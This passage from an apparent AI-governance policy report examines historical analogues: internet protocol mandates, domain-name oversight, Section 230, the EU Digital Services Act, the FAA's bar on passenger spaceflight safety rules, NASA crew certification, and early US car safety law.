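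ARPANET's first protocol, NCP, worked only inside that network. In 1974 the researchers Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design for connecting separate networks, which became TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each packet of data and passes it from one network to the next. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order at the other end and resends any that go missing.

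The Defense Department made everyone on ARPANET switch to TCP/IP. *NCP/TCP transition plan*, written by Jon Postel in November 1981, set deadlines for each organization to start work by January 1982 and finish by January 1, 1983. On that day DARPA stopped supporting the old protocol, NCP, and anyone who had not switched lost their connection. DARPA had also paid programmers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, so much of the software already existed.

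*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces a rival to the internet's protocols to 1977, when British computer companies asked the International Organization for Standardization to write open standards for networks. They hoped to weaken IBM and the telephone monopolies, whose systems worked poorly with anyone else's. The resulting standard, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to email and file transfer at the top, with protocols for each.

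Delegates from ten countries attended the first full OSI meeting, and many had business interests to protect. Telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a fixed path before any data moved, as it did for a call, while many computer scientists wanted each packet to travel independently. The committees included both options, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

OSI still seemed likely to become the standard for computer networking. Governments in Europe, North America and Asia backed it, as did IBM and General Motors. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted the advice, although it had funded TCP/IP itself. The decision made more sense then than it seems to now, because the internet was still a research network that did not allow ordinary commercial traffic, and companies that wanted to connect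 different makes of computer had few other options in prospect.

In 1988 the Commerce Department made a selection of OSI protocols a federal purchasing standard, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP. From August 15, 1990, agencies buying network equipment had to specify these protocols wherever the protocols provided the functions they needed. One aim, listed in NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), was to stimulate the development of commercial OSI products. The government hoped its orders would create a market, as it later hoped to do with the Clipper chip.

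### Why the purchasing rule failed

GOSIP controlled what agencies asked for when they bought equipment, but it had little effect on what they used. The same 1991 document let them also buy other protocols "for the indefinite future," and the head of an agency could waive the rule if it harmed the agency's work or cost too much. An office could satisfy the rule by buying OSI software and go on using TCP/IP. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported in 1994 that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule had stayed in its wrapping, though its sources were unnamed observers and the claim may be exaggerated.

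Agencies had good reasons to prefer TCP/IP. The universities and laboratories they worked with already used it, and an OSI system could not communicate with those partners directly. Companies could implement TCP/IP for free but had to buy the OSI standards as paper documents. When NIST set up a panel to review the policy, it acknowledged that fewer commercial products existed for OSI than for the internet protocols. During the same years, another part of the government, the National Science Foundation (NSF), was paying for a fast-growing national network that used TCP/IP.

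In *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, Bradner (1994) wrote that the government set up the panel because TCP/IP kept spreading despite the rule. Bradner helped run the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that maintains the internet's protocols, and was delighted that the panel's draft treated IETF standards as equal to those of official international bodies. According to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994), the panel of nine federal employees found that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. It recommended that agencies choose their own protocols, considering cost, their existing equipment and what was on the market.

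In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement to specify GOSIP and let agencies use IETF standards. It also dropped the aim of stimulating OSI products from the list of objectives. These changes ratified a choice that agencies and companies had already made.

The government ordered two changes of protocol within a decade, and only the first succeeded. In 1983 the Defense Department owned the network, which had a few hundred computers, and could disconnect anyone who refused to switch. By 1990, when the second order, GOSIP, applied, it bound federal agencies but not most of the people they needed to reach.

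GOSIP is some evidence against Kim's view that the internet's public foundations kept purchasing and standards useful, because a federal purchasing rule could not replace those foundations once other people depended on them. It is weaker evidence against using purchases to make products safer. A protocol is little use to a buyer whose partners use another one, but a safer product can protect its buyer even if nobody else has it.

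### Early choices that lasted

While the government led, it did little to make the internet secure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses this history to argue that early design choices persist. The first protocols served a small community whose members mostly trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and within a day it had infected 5 to 10 percent of the computers on the internet. The government prosecuted Morris but made no structural reform. By the time the network was commercial, the report argues, its security flaws were entrenched.

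The limited supply of addresses is better evidence for that argument than the Morris program. The version of IP in use since 1983 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for a worldwide network. Engineers defined a version with more addresses in 1996, but Russell reports that it carried about 1 percent of the traffic in 2013. The Morris program, by contrast, exploited weak passwords and mistakes in particular programs, such as mail software, which the owners could correct without redesigning the network.

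Some early choices proved reversible. Most web pages once traveled unencrypted, but encryption became normal in the 2010s, largely because browser makers began to warn users about unencrypted sites and a nonprofit gave away the certificates that sites needed. A few companies controlled the browsers almost everyone used, so they could make a change that would have been very hard to negotiate with millions of website owners.

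For the internet's first two decades, the US government had more control over it than it has ever had over frontier AI. The government owned the main networks, paid the designers and could set the terms of connection. It used that control to make computers compatible and gave security a lower priority. Leading a technology gives a government the chance to make it safer, but doesn't ensure that officials will try.

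### Handing over the network

NSF set up NSFNET in 1985 to link supercomputer centers, and it soon became the backbone of the American internet, connecting regional networks to one another. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) reports that by 1989 its traffic was doubling every seven months. Merit, a nonprofit, ran the network with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Private internet providers were appearing across the country, and NSF decided to stop operating a network and concentrate on research.

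NSF replaced the single NSFNET backbone with several commercial ones that met at exchange points, and it picked the companies that would run those points. It also helped the regional networks pay for new connections. They were supposed to leave NSFNET by October 31, 1994, but all of them missed the date, one by a day and others by months, partly because their new providers were not ready and they were reluctant to leave. NSF shut the backbone down on April 30, 1995, with few problems. Most of the regional networks had moved to MCI or Sprint.

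About 16 million people used the internet that year (Kende, 2015, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*). When the government gave up the backbone, it also gave up the power to refuse a connection to anyone who rejected its terms, which had worked in 1983.

The White House soon made this withdrawal a general policy. Leslie Simon (1998), in *Present at the Creation*, called the change "an extraordinary turnabout." In December 1992 Al Gore, then vice president-elect, had said that the federal government should build the next high-capacity networks and later pass them to industry. In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, written under Ira Magaziner, an adviser to President Clinton. It declared that "the private sector must continue to lead" and that governments should encourage companies to regulate themselves and avoid new restrictions on online business. It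 argued that technology and business models were changing so fast that rules would probably be out of date before they took effect.

Clinton sent the principles to every federal agency the same day. The White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997) told agencies to refrain from "new and unnecessary regulations" on internet commerce. But the administration also sought stronger copyright protection, expected that electronic payments might eventually need government oversight, and was still restricting exports of encryption.

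The Clinton administration had also supported a 1996 law that made it a crime to show minors indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down most of that rule in *Reno v. ACLU*, five days before the Framework appeared, and Clinton's memorandum asked industry to develop filters and ratings for parents instead. A narrower law succeeded in 1998. It required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and many sites responded by telling younger children that they could not join. Congress could impose a specific duty even when the government was most committed to private leadership.

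Officials had less success when they tried to change the protocols. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks the early internet may be the best case for private leadership of a technology, but notes that such leadership could limit the government's ability to protect its own interests. The IETF once refused an American request to alter protocols so that investigators could get lawful access to communications. The government had more power over the companies that owned the cables. A 1994 law required telephone companies to ensure their networks could be wiretapped, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended it to broadband providers.

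### Domain names

The domain name system translates between the names people use, such as example.com, and the numerical addresses computers use to find each other. Its top level is a short file, the root zone, which lists the endings such as .com and .org and the machines that hold the records for each. In 1998 thirteen root servers gave out copies of this file. A company called Network Solutions ran the master server under a government contract, and the other twelve copied it. The file is a chokepoint because whoever edits it decides which endings exist.

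Postel, who had written the TCP/IP timetable, also managed the system of names and numbers from the University of Southern California, on a Defense Department contract. On January 28, 1998, he emailed the operators of the other root servers and asked them to copy the file from his own machine. Eight did, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, although Tech Monitor reported five at the time. Users noticed nothing, because Postel's file was identical to the original. But he had not asked the government, which was days away from publishing its own plan for the system. Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, told the Associated Press, "We're very concerned" (quoted in Donelan, 2003, *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core*).

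Postel told reporters that he was running a test. Craig Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, published the emails. In the first one, Postel did not mention a test and described the change as "a small step" toward having his own office edit and publish the root zone. Magaziner later told Simon that Postel had suggested the word "test" during a phone call to save face. Magaziner was on the other side of the dispute, but the email supports his version. On February 3 Postel announced that the test was complete and asked the operators to switch back.

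Postel, a researcher whom the operators trusted, redirected part of the internet's central directory without permission for about a week. The government regained control quickly because it funded Postel's work and had a contract with Network Solutions, so it could put pressure on both.

The government then gave the job to a private organization, as Clinton's memorandum had instructed. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, was founded later in 1998. The Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN and the right to approve every change to the root zone. The department rarely interfered in public, but in 2005, after complaints from conservative groups, it asked ICANN to delay a proposed .xxx ending for pornography. ICANN rejected the ending in 2007 and approved it in 2011.

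Other governments resented this arrangement, and Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance made it harder to defend. The next year the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its oversight role, provided that no government or group of governments took its place. Supporters argued that this would help the United States resist proposals to put governments in control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Should the U.S. Relinquish Its Authority Over the Internet Domain Name System?* (2016). The contract expired on October 1, 2016. NTIA (2016), the Commerce Department agency in charge, reported that on October 20 it also stopped requiring Verisign, the successor to Network Solutions, to get approval for changes to the root zone.

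American authorities still have influence over domain names because the companies that manage them are in the United States. Verisign runs .com, and American courts can order it to hand over a .com address used for fraud or piracy, wherever the owner lives. This power comes from ordinary law and did not depend on the contract through which the government supervised the root, so the government kept it after giving up that supervision.

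### Section 230

Congress had already settled who would be legally responsible for what people posted online. Earlier court rulings had given services a reason not to review the material they carried. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not responsible for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because it did not review the contents. In 1995 a New York court ruled that its rival Prodigy could be sued over a message on one of its boards, because Prodigy removed offensive posts and so resembled a publisher.

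Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in February 1996, reversed the Prodigy ruling. Under it, a service cannot be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of material that someone else provides, and it is not liable for removing material in good faith. If someone posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can sue that person but usually cannot sue the forum. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection applies even if the victim has told the company about the post. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

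Even a start-up without a large legal department could therefore let millions of strangers post on its website without checking what they wrote. The law protected online services when they were small, and its terms stayed the same after some of them became among the largest companies in the world. It also removed liability, one of the main pressures on companies to make products safer when no regulator exists. Platforms still removed much harmful material, but mostly for their own reasons, such as keeping users and advertisers.

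Copyright gives some idea of how platforms might have behaved if they had been liable for what users posted. A 1998 law protects a platform from copyright claims only if it takes down infringing material when the owner complains. Platforms faced no similar legal pressure over defamation or harassment. In 2007, the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion. That year YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works. Commercial deals with music and film companies also gave YouTube a reason to build the system, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

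Congress later showed that it could still change products through liability. In March 2018, more than twenty years after Section 230 was enacted, it passed a law removing some of the section's protection for services that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days Craigslist closed its entire personals section in the United States because it did not want to risk the rest of its business. The closure also removed a good deal of lawful speech, including ordinary dating advertisements.

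### The Digital Services Act

In 2000, the European Union adopted its own liability protection for platforms. It was less generous than Section 230, because a company could lose it by leaving illegal material online after learning about it. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept that rule and added duties that grow with the size of the service.

All online platforms except the smallest must explain their decisions to remove posts and give users a way to appeal. They may not show minors advertising based on profiles built from their personal data, or design their pages to trick people into making choices. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create, such as harm to children or to elections, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit each year. They must keep a public library of advertisements, give researchers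 access to data, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

These duties first applied to the largest services in August 2023. The Commission imposed its first fine, €120 million, on X, formerly Twitter, in December 2025. It found that X misled users by selling blue check marks that had once indicated a verified identity, kept an inadequate advertising library, and obstructed researchers. X challenged the decision in court in February 2026. That month the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications were addictive and broke the law. As of February 2026, the Commission had not fined any company for failing to reduce the broad risks that large platforms must assess under the act.

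The US government objected strongly. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the act, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. As with Britain's order to Apple, regulating an American company had led to a dispute with the American government.

Much of the act's visible result is paperwork. Platforms have filed billions of records of removed posts in a public database, and they publish long risk assessments in which they largely judge themselves. But some products did change:

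- In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that paid users in points for watching videos. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, TikTok withdrew them within days, and it later made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.
- LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target European users by the groups they had joined, which could reveal their religion or politics, after the Commission asked about the practice.
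- TikTok stopped showing personalized advertising to European users aged 13 to 17.
- Instagram, Facebook and TikTok gave Europeans feeds that do not use profiling. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop switching users back to the profiled version when they reopened the app.

Most of these changes applied only in Europe, which suggests that the law caused them. They followed from specific bans or from a threat against one identifiable feature. The general duty to reduce risk has been slower to show results, partly because the Commission has to prove that a company's own judgment about its risks was unreasonable. The duty's effects are also harder to observe, since a company may quietly drop a feature that its lawyers expect to cause trouble. The act has changed some details of how platforms work, but so far it has left the main design of their services, and the business of selling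 attention to advertisers, largely unchanged.

### Two explanations of the internet's success

In *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024), the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that the Clinton administration's light regulation in the 1990s let people build online services without asking permission, and that this produced an industry worth 10 percent of the American economy by 2022. It contrasts the United States, home to 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies, with Europe, where it blames heavier regulation for driving away investors and founders.

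Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) attributes the internet's openness to earlier government action that stopped the owners of the infrastructure from closing it. Public money paid for the first networks. A 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T open up its patents, and in 1969 IBM, under antitrust pressure, began to sell software separately from its machines. Telephone companies had to carry other people's data on equal terms, so they could not keep the new services off their lines. Companies that had benefited from this openness later became gatekeepers themselves.

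R Street's comparison with Europe is weaker than it looks, because Europe also protected platforms from most liability after 2000, and American companies had other advantages, including more venture capital and a huge market with one main language. Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all existed before the Framework. Section 230, which R Street's article does not mention by name, supports its position better, because sites that publish millions of strangers' posts would have struggled under the Prodigy ruling. Brookings is more convincing about how the network came to be open, but it admits that some of the decisions it praises were lucky, since nobody in 1956 was trying to make the web possible.

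The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the same system. In 1980 the FCC decided to keep regulating basic data transmission over telephone lines and to leave the services that used those lines unregulated. Strict rules for the telephone companies helped online businesses grow without needing anyone's permission. An argument for leaving a new technology alone is therefore incomplete if it cites the internet but omits those rules.

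That division also helps explain why governments later struggled to regulate the platforms. The FCC could impose open access on telephone companies because it had supervised them since 1934. No American agency had comparable authority over search engines or social networks, and Congress had removed much of their liability in 1996. Governments that wanted safer platforms first had to write new laws, which the companies already had the money to fight.

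## Passenger spaceflight: a legal bar on safety rules

Congress left internet companies mostly unregulated, and it went further with passenger spaceflight. In 2004 it passed a law that bars the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), from writing most rules to protect the people on board. Congress originally set the bar to last eight years but has extended it eight times, and it now runs until January 1, 2028. In the same period, NASA imposed detailed safety requirements on the companies that wanted to carry its astronauts.

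### The flights of 2004

Until 2004 only governments had sent people into space. That June the Californian company Scaled Composites flew a pilot just above 100 kilometers in SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had paid for. Two more flights that fall won a $10 million prize for private spaceflight, and Richard Branson founded Virgin Galactic to sell seats on a larger version of the plane.

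Congress expected paying passengers to follow soon. In December it passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, which gave the FAA authority over the safety of people on board for the first time but suspended most of that authority for eight years. *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period* explains that legislators did not want to stifle a new business. They also thought that a few years of flights would show which rules it needed, so the suspension became known as the "learning period". Representative James Oberstar objected that the FAA would have to wait for people to die before it could act.

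Because the bar is a statute, neither the FAA nor the president can lift it. The president could, however, revoke the 2026 executive order refusing mandatory licensing for AI models by signing a new order.

### What the FAA may still regulate

Nobody may launch people from the United States without the FAA's permission, and the agency can attach any condition it needs to protect the public, property or national security. It limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 1 in 10,000 per launch, but has no such limit for passengers.

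Pilots are a partial exception. The FAA treats them as part of the system that keeps a spacecraft from hitting anyone on the ground, so it can set medical and training standards for them and require basic life support. The FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) put these rules into effect. Companies must also teach passengers what to do in an emergency. But the agency cannot tell a company how to design a cabin or an escape system to protect passengers, and it has no authority over a spacecraft in orbit.

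Branson's own flight in July 2021 showed how the division works. On the way down, his craft strayed out of its assigned airspace and could have endangered other aircraft. The FAA grounded Virgin Galactic until the company changed its procedures. If the flight had endangered only the people on board, the agency could have acted only under a narrow exception in the law.

### Informed consent

The law gives passengers information about the risks instead of protection from them. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, a company must tell each customer in writing, before taking any money, that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must also describe the risks of launch and reentry and the safety record of that type of vehicle. The government must tell passengers what it learned about the risks when it set the company's insurance requirements. The passenger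 then signs a consent form.

Passengers and the company also waive claims against each other. If someone on the ground is hurt, the company's insurance pays up to a certain amount, and the government covers further claims up to a much higher limit. A spaceflight company still has a strong commercial reason to avoid killing its customers, but it has less reason to fear lawsuits from their families. Section 230 similarly removed much of the legal pressure on online platforms.

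Consent means little if the passenger cannot judge the risk. *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a review ordered by Congress and carried out for the research organization RAND, could not assess individual companies' safety practices because the companies treat that information as proprietary. A tourist is unlikely to get information that analysts with a congressional mandate could not. Two of the RAND researchers later made the same point publicly, in a passage quoted in Inside Outer Space's *Report Flags Safety of Commercial Space Travel*, and called for an end to the bar.

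### Eight extensions

The notes to the U.S. Code record every change to the date on which the FAA may begin proposing passenger safety rules:

| Date of the law | FAA may propose rules from |
|---|---|
| December 23, 2004 (original act) | December 23, 2012 |
| February 14, 2012 | October 1, 2015 |
| September 30, 2015 | April 1, 2016 |
| November 25, 2015 | October 1, 2023 |
| September 30, 2023 | January 1, 2024 |
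| December 26, 2023 | March 9, 2024 |
| March 8, 2024 | May 11, 2024 |
| May 16, 2024 | January 1, 2025 |
| December 23, 2024 | January 1, 2028 |

Going by these dates, the bar lapsed for five days in May 2024, and the FAA proposed no rules during that time. The latest extension became law as part of the annual defense bill, exactly twenty years after the original act. SpaceNews described it as a priority for the industry. A House bill would have kept the bar longer, until October 2031.

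Congress had a reasonable excuse for the earlier extensions. After SpaceShipOne, no private American craft took anyone to space for fourteen years, until 2018, so there was very little to learn from. But by May 2025 companies had flown 51 commercial missions with people on board, more of them since 2021 than in the previous 17 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). Five of the eight extensions date from this busier period.

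The date did not change in 2025, and PolicyRisk's *Title 51 National and Commercial Space Programs*, a copy of the law from spring 2026, still gives January 1, 2028. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its rules on reentry risks and on flight abort, which means deliberately ending a flight that threatens the public. The FAA plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027. These proposals mainly concern people outside the spacecraft.

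### The exception, and the crash of 2014

Despite the bar, the FAA has always been able to restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on a commercial flight, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of death or serious injury. The FAA does not have to use this power. If it does, it must describe the incident that justifies the rule, and the rule can cover only flights that carry people for pay.

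One accident has met these conditions. SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic, had a tail that swung upward to slow and steady the craft as it fell back into the atmosphere. Locks held the tail down during the climb. Under the flight plan, the copilot was to unlock it at 1.4 times the speed of sound, when it would stay down without the locks. On a test flight on October 31, 2014, the copilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked it at just over 0.8 times the speed of sound. At that speed, the air pushed the tail upward harder than its motors could resist, so it swung up and the craft broke apart, about 13 seconds after its carrier aircraft released it. Alsbury died, and the pilot, Peter Siebold, was badly hurt.

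The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that a single human error had destroyed the craft and that Scaled had not guarded against it. The company assumed that trained pilots would work the locks correctly every time. The NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) is nearly as critical of the FAA. Existing rules already required Scaled to analyze hazards that human error could cause. In 2013 the FAA noticed that the company's analysis did not meet this requirement, but it issued a waiver that Scaled had not requested instead of demanding a better analysis. It issued more waivers in May and October 2014. The FAA granted these waivers without understanding whether the company's other precautions would protect against one catastrophic mistake.

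Timing weakened the FAA's position. Scaled had already designed and built the craft when its consultations with the FAA began, about two years before the company applied for a permit. A serious objection could have been difficult and expensive to resolve. Collingridge's dilemma usually concerns whole industries, but here it applied to a single vehicle that had not yet carried a customer.

The FAA issued no new regulations after the crash, and the NTSB had not recommended any. The NTSB had asked for guidance on human error, closer contact between the FAA's experts and permit applicants, and a better database of lessons from accidents. Virgin Galactic fixed the specific problem itself by adding a device that stops the crew from unlocking the tail too early.

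The crash can't be blamed on the bar alone, because the FAA had a relevant rule, which it justified as protection for the public, and waived it. But the exception to the bar can do little, even after an accident. A rule based on this crash could have restricted tails that a pilot can unlock too soon, but only one company flew such a tail. The wider lesson is that no single mistake should be able to destroy a spacecraft of any design, and a rule tied to the features that failed in one crash could not easily require that.

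### NASA as a customer

NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and then had to buy seats to the International Space Station from Russia, which eventually cost $90 million each. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing and SpaceX to develop spacecraft and fly its astronauts. The companies would own the spacecraft, but NASA would decide whether the vehicles were safe enough to use.

Its best-known requirement is a maximum chance of losing the crew, 1 in 270 per mission, or 0.37 percent. Nobody could measure this by flying, since it would take hundreds of missions. Engineers estimate it instead, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment:

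1. They list the ways a mission could kill the crew, such as an engine explosion, a parachute failure or a piece of debris piercing the hull in orbit.
2. They estimate how likely each one is, from tests of the parts and the record of similar hardware.
3. They estimate how often a backup, such as the escape system, would save the crew.
4. They combine the results into a single probability for the whole mission.

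NASA's limit is stricter than the Shuttle's record, but a spacecraft that met it would still be far from safe by ordinary standards. The Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. A spacecraft that exactly met the limit would have roughly a 5 percent chance of losing a crew over 13 missions. American airlines had fewer than one accident of any kind per 660,000 scheduled flights in 2023.

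The number was only one part of certification. NASA's engineers reviewed designs and test results, and the companies had to fly each spacecraft without a crew and then with a test crew before regular missions could begin. NASA also wanted seven successful flights of the final version of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket before astronauts rode on it. Shortly before the first crewed flight of SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, in 2020, the agency put the risk at 1 in 276, just inside the limit. That margin is too small to mean much, given how uncertain the inputs are. The reviews and test flights were probably more useful than the estimate, because they could reveal faults that nobody had thought to include in it.

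The requirements clearly steered SpaceX's design. The company had announced that Crew Dragon would land on the ground using rocket engines. In 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it had dropped the plan largely because proving it safe for crews would have taken too much effort. The capsule now comes down in the sea under parachutes.

NASA could also refuse to use a vehicle, as it did with Boeing's Starliner in 2024. Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the station, but several of its thrusters failed on the way. NASA decided that the spacecraft was not safe enough to bring them home, so it landed empty. The two astronauts spent more than nine months in space before SpaceX brought them back. *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA has made the next flight cargo only and does not expect to put people aboard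 again until 2028.

That decision was possible because NASA had a second supplier. It had wanted two from the start, partly to avoid relying on one. With Starliner out of use, SpaceX is the only American company that can take astronauts to the station, and NASA would find it much harder to turn SpaceX away. NASA is also exposed if SpaceX withdraws. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, Musk announced that SpaceX would start retiring its Dragon capsule immediately, then reversed himself within hours.

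Some private passengers benefit from NASA's work because SpaceX sells trips on the same type of capsule, a design that government engineers have examined closely. But NASA's contract does not cover those flights, and SpaceX can modify the capsule for them, as it did in 2021 when it replaced the docking equipment with a glass dome. People who buy a short trip to the edge of space from Blue Origin or Virgin Galactic fly in vehicles that no government agency has certified for passengers.

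### Too few flights, or a period that never ends

Companies argue that nobody yet knows which rules would help. The accident record partly supports them. By May 2025 there had been one catastrophic failure, the 2014 crash, in 36 short suborbital flights, and none in 15 orbital flights. Fifteen flights prove very little, because even if the true risk were 1 in 50, much worse than NASA allows, there would be about a three in four chance of completing 15 flights without a catastrophic failure.

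The vehicles also differ so much that a rule suited to a capsule that lands by parachute may make no sense for a rocket plane. A bad rule could lock in an early design, and a senior SpaceX executive warned that regulating too soon could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage". The companies also doubt that the FAA has enough staff to regulate passenger safety, since its space office already struggles to fill its posts and keep up with launch licenses.

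The FAA disagreed in 2023, telling Congress that both the agency and the industry were ready for the bar to end. Voluntary industry standards were supposed to fill the gap, but the FAA found them less developed than it had expected. It suggested that the lack of regulation might be part of the reason, because companies had no legal requirements to write standards for. Ligor and colleagues also recommended letting the bar expire and giving the FAA more money, though they did not propose particular rules or say when the agency should issue them.

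Their review identifies a problem with waiting until the industry is ready. The FAA drew up indicators of readiness in 2017, but many were too vague to measure, and companies kept much of the relevant data to themselves, so nobody could show that the learning period had achieved its purpose. The industry members of the FAA's advisory committee wanted to wait until flights were "routine and the flight rates substantial, which could take decades."

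NASA's experience weakens the case for waiting. NASA used what it knew from earlier spacecraft to write demanding requirements for Crew Dragon and Starliner before either had flown. The comparison has limits, because NASA was buying one kind of trip and paid billions of dollars for it, while a general rule would have to cover very different vehicles at their owners' expense. The industry therefore has a fair argument against detailed design rules, but a much weaker one against a duty to report failures and near misses to the FAA in confidence. Such a duty would not lock companies into any design, and it would produce the knowledge that the learning period was supposed to provide. Congress has given airlines legal protection for safety data they share voluntarily, but it has not done the same for spaceflight companies.

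The FAA also has a conflicting mission, since the law requires it to promote commercial spaceflight as well as regulate it. Congress removed the agency's similar duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a major airline crash.

In 2023 the FAA estimated that it would need about five years from setting up an industry advisory group to publish a final rule. It set up the group that April, but the group's recommendations were still not public in May 2025. The law lets officials discuss possible rules with companies before 2028 but not formally propose them. Even if Congress lets the bar expire on time, passengers are unlikely to have binding protection much before 2030.

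## Car safety: binding rules after sixty years

Cars were also sold in the United States for more than sixty years before any federal agency had general power over how safely companies designed them. In 1966, Congress gave a new agency the power to set binding safety rules for every new car. The car industry was then the largest in the country, and a Senate committee estimated that one in six Americans worked in it, supplied it or serviced its products. A government can therefore impose safety rules late, even on powerful companies. But airbags did not become compulsory until the late 1990s, almost thirty years after regulators first proposed requiring something like them.

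### Roads and drivers first

Carmakers decided what to build, while governments built roads, licensed drivers and enforced traffic laws. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) recounts that the industry supported this arrangement and kept making cars bigger, faster and more powerful. Companies believed that safety did not sell. In 1956 Ford advertised a car with a package of safety features, including stronger door latches. The car sold poorly, according to Weingroff, and carmakers stopped mentioning safety in their advertising.

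For decades the roads became less dangerous anyway. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives 24.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 and 4.92 in 1961. But by 1966 the rate had risen to 5.50, and 50,894 people died that year, 40 percent more than in 1961.

Researchers had meanwhile learned more about how people die in crashes. A group at Cornell University had been collecting injury records from accidents since the early 1950s. In a crash, the car hits something, and a moment later the people inside hit the steering column or the dashboard, or fly out through a door. Engineers could do a great deal about this second collision, whoever had caused the first. In 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, and Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published separate articles arguing that the industry already knew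 how to build safer cars.

### Safety standards for government cars

Congress started with the cars that the government bought. Under *Public Law 88-515* (1964), federal agencies could buy only cars with the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency. GSA published its list in June 1965 as *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles*, to take effect in September 1966. The list included padded dashboards, stronger door latches and brakes with a backup circuit.

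The government bought less than 1 percent of new cars, so it had little power as a customer. Carmakers put many of the same features on the 1967 models they sold to the public, but by then they also expected a general law, so it is hard to separate the effect of government purchasing from that of the coming law.

The purchasing standards mattered more as a draft for binding rules. The 1966 act gave the new agency less than five months to issue its first rules and told it to base them on existing standards. The few available included GSA's list and standards written by the industry's engineers. Officials could therefore issue rules without first doing years of research.

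GSA's standards did not stay ahead of the general rules for long. GSA could pay no more than $1,500 for a sedan, and in 1968 its buyers complained that few companies were bidding (Walberg 1968). Carmakers had millions of other buyers, unlike the companies that later built NASA's crewed spacecraft. In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged GSA to once again set stricter standards for government cars, so that regulators could learn from the results before extending those standards to all cars.

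### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 act

In March 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on what the federal government was doing about traffic safety. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) counts 11 hearings and 46 witnesses over the next year. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, Nader accused carmakers of putting style and power ahead of safety. He singled out the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM), for a tendency to skid and roll over. In February 1966 he told the senators that drivers would always make mistakes and that cars should protect them when they did.

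GM had hired private detectives to find something to discredit Nader. They asked his friends and relatives about his politics and why he was unmarried. The day after his testimony, two men followed him into a Senate office building, where a guard became suspicious of them. When Ribicoff's staff director heard about it, he told the senator, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." GM admitted to the investigation in March, and its president, James Roche, apologized at a televised hearing. Nader sued and settled for $425,000, then used what was left after expenses to monitor GM.

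President Lyndon Johnson had sent Congress a car safety bill a week before GM's admission. The scandal led Congress to make the bill tougher, and nobody in either house voted against it. *Automotive News* ran the headline "Tough safety law strips auto industry of freedom." Robert Lutz, a GM executive at the time, said fifty years later that he still disliked Nader and his book, but that "there was definitely a role for government in auto safety."

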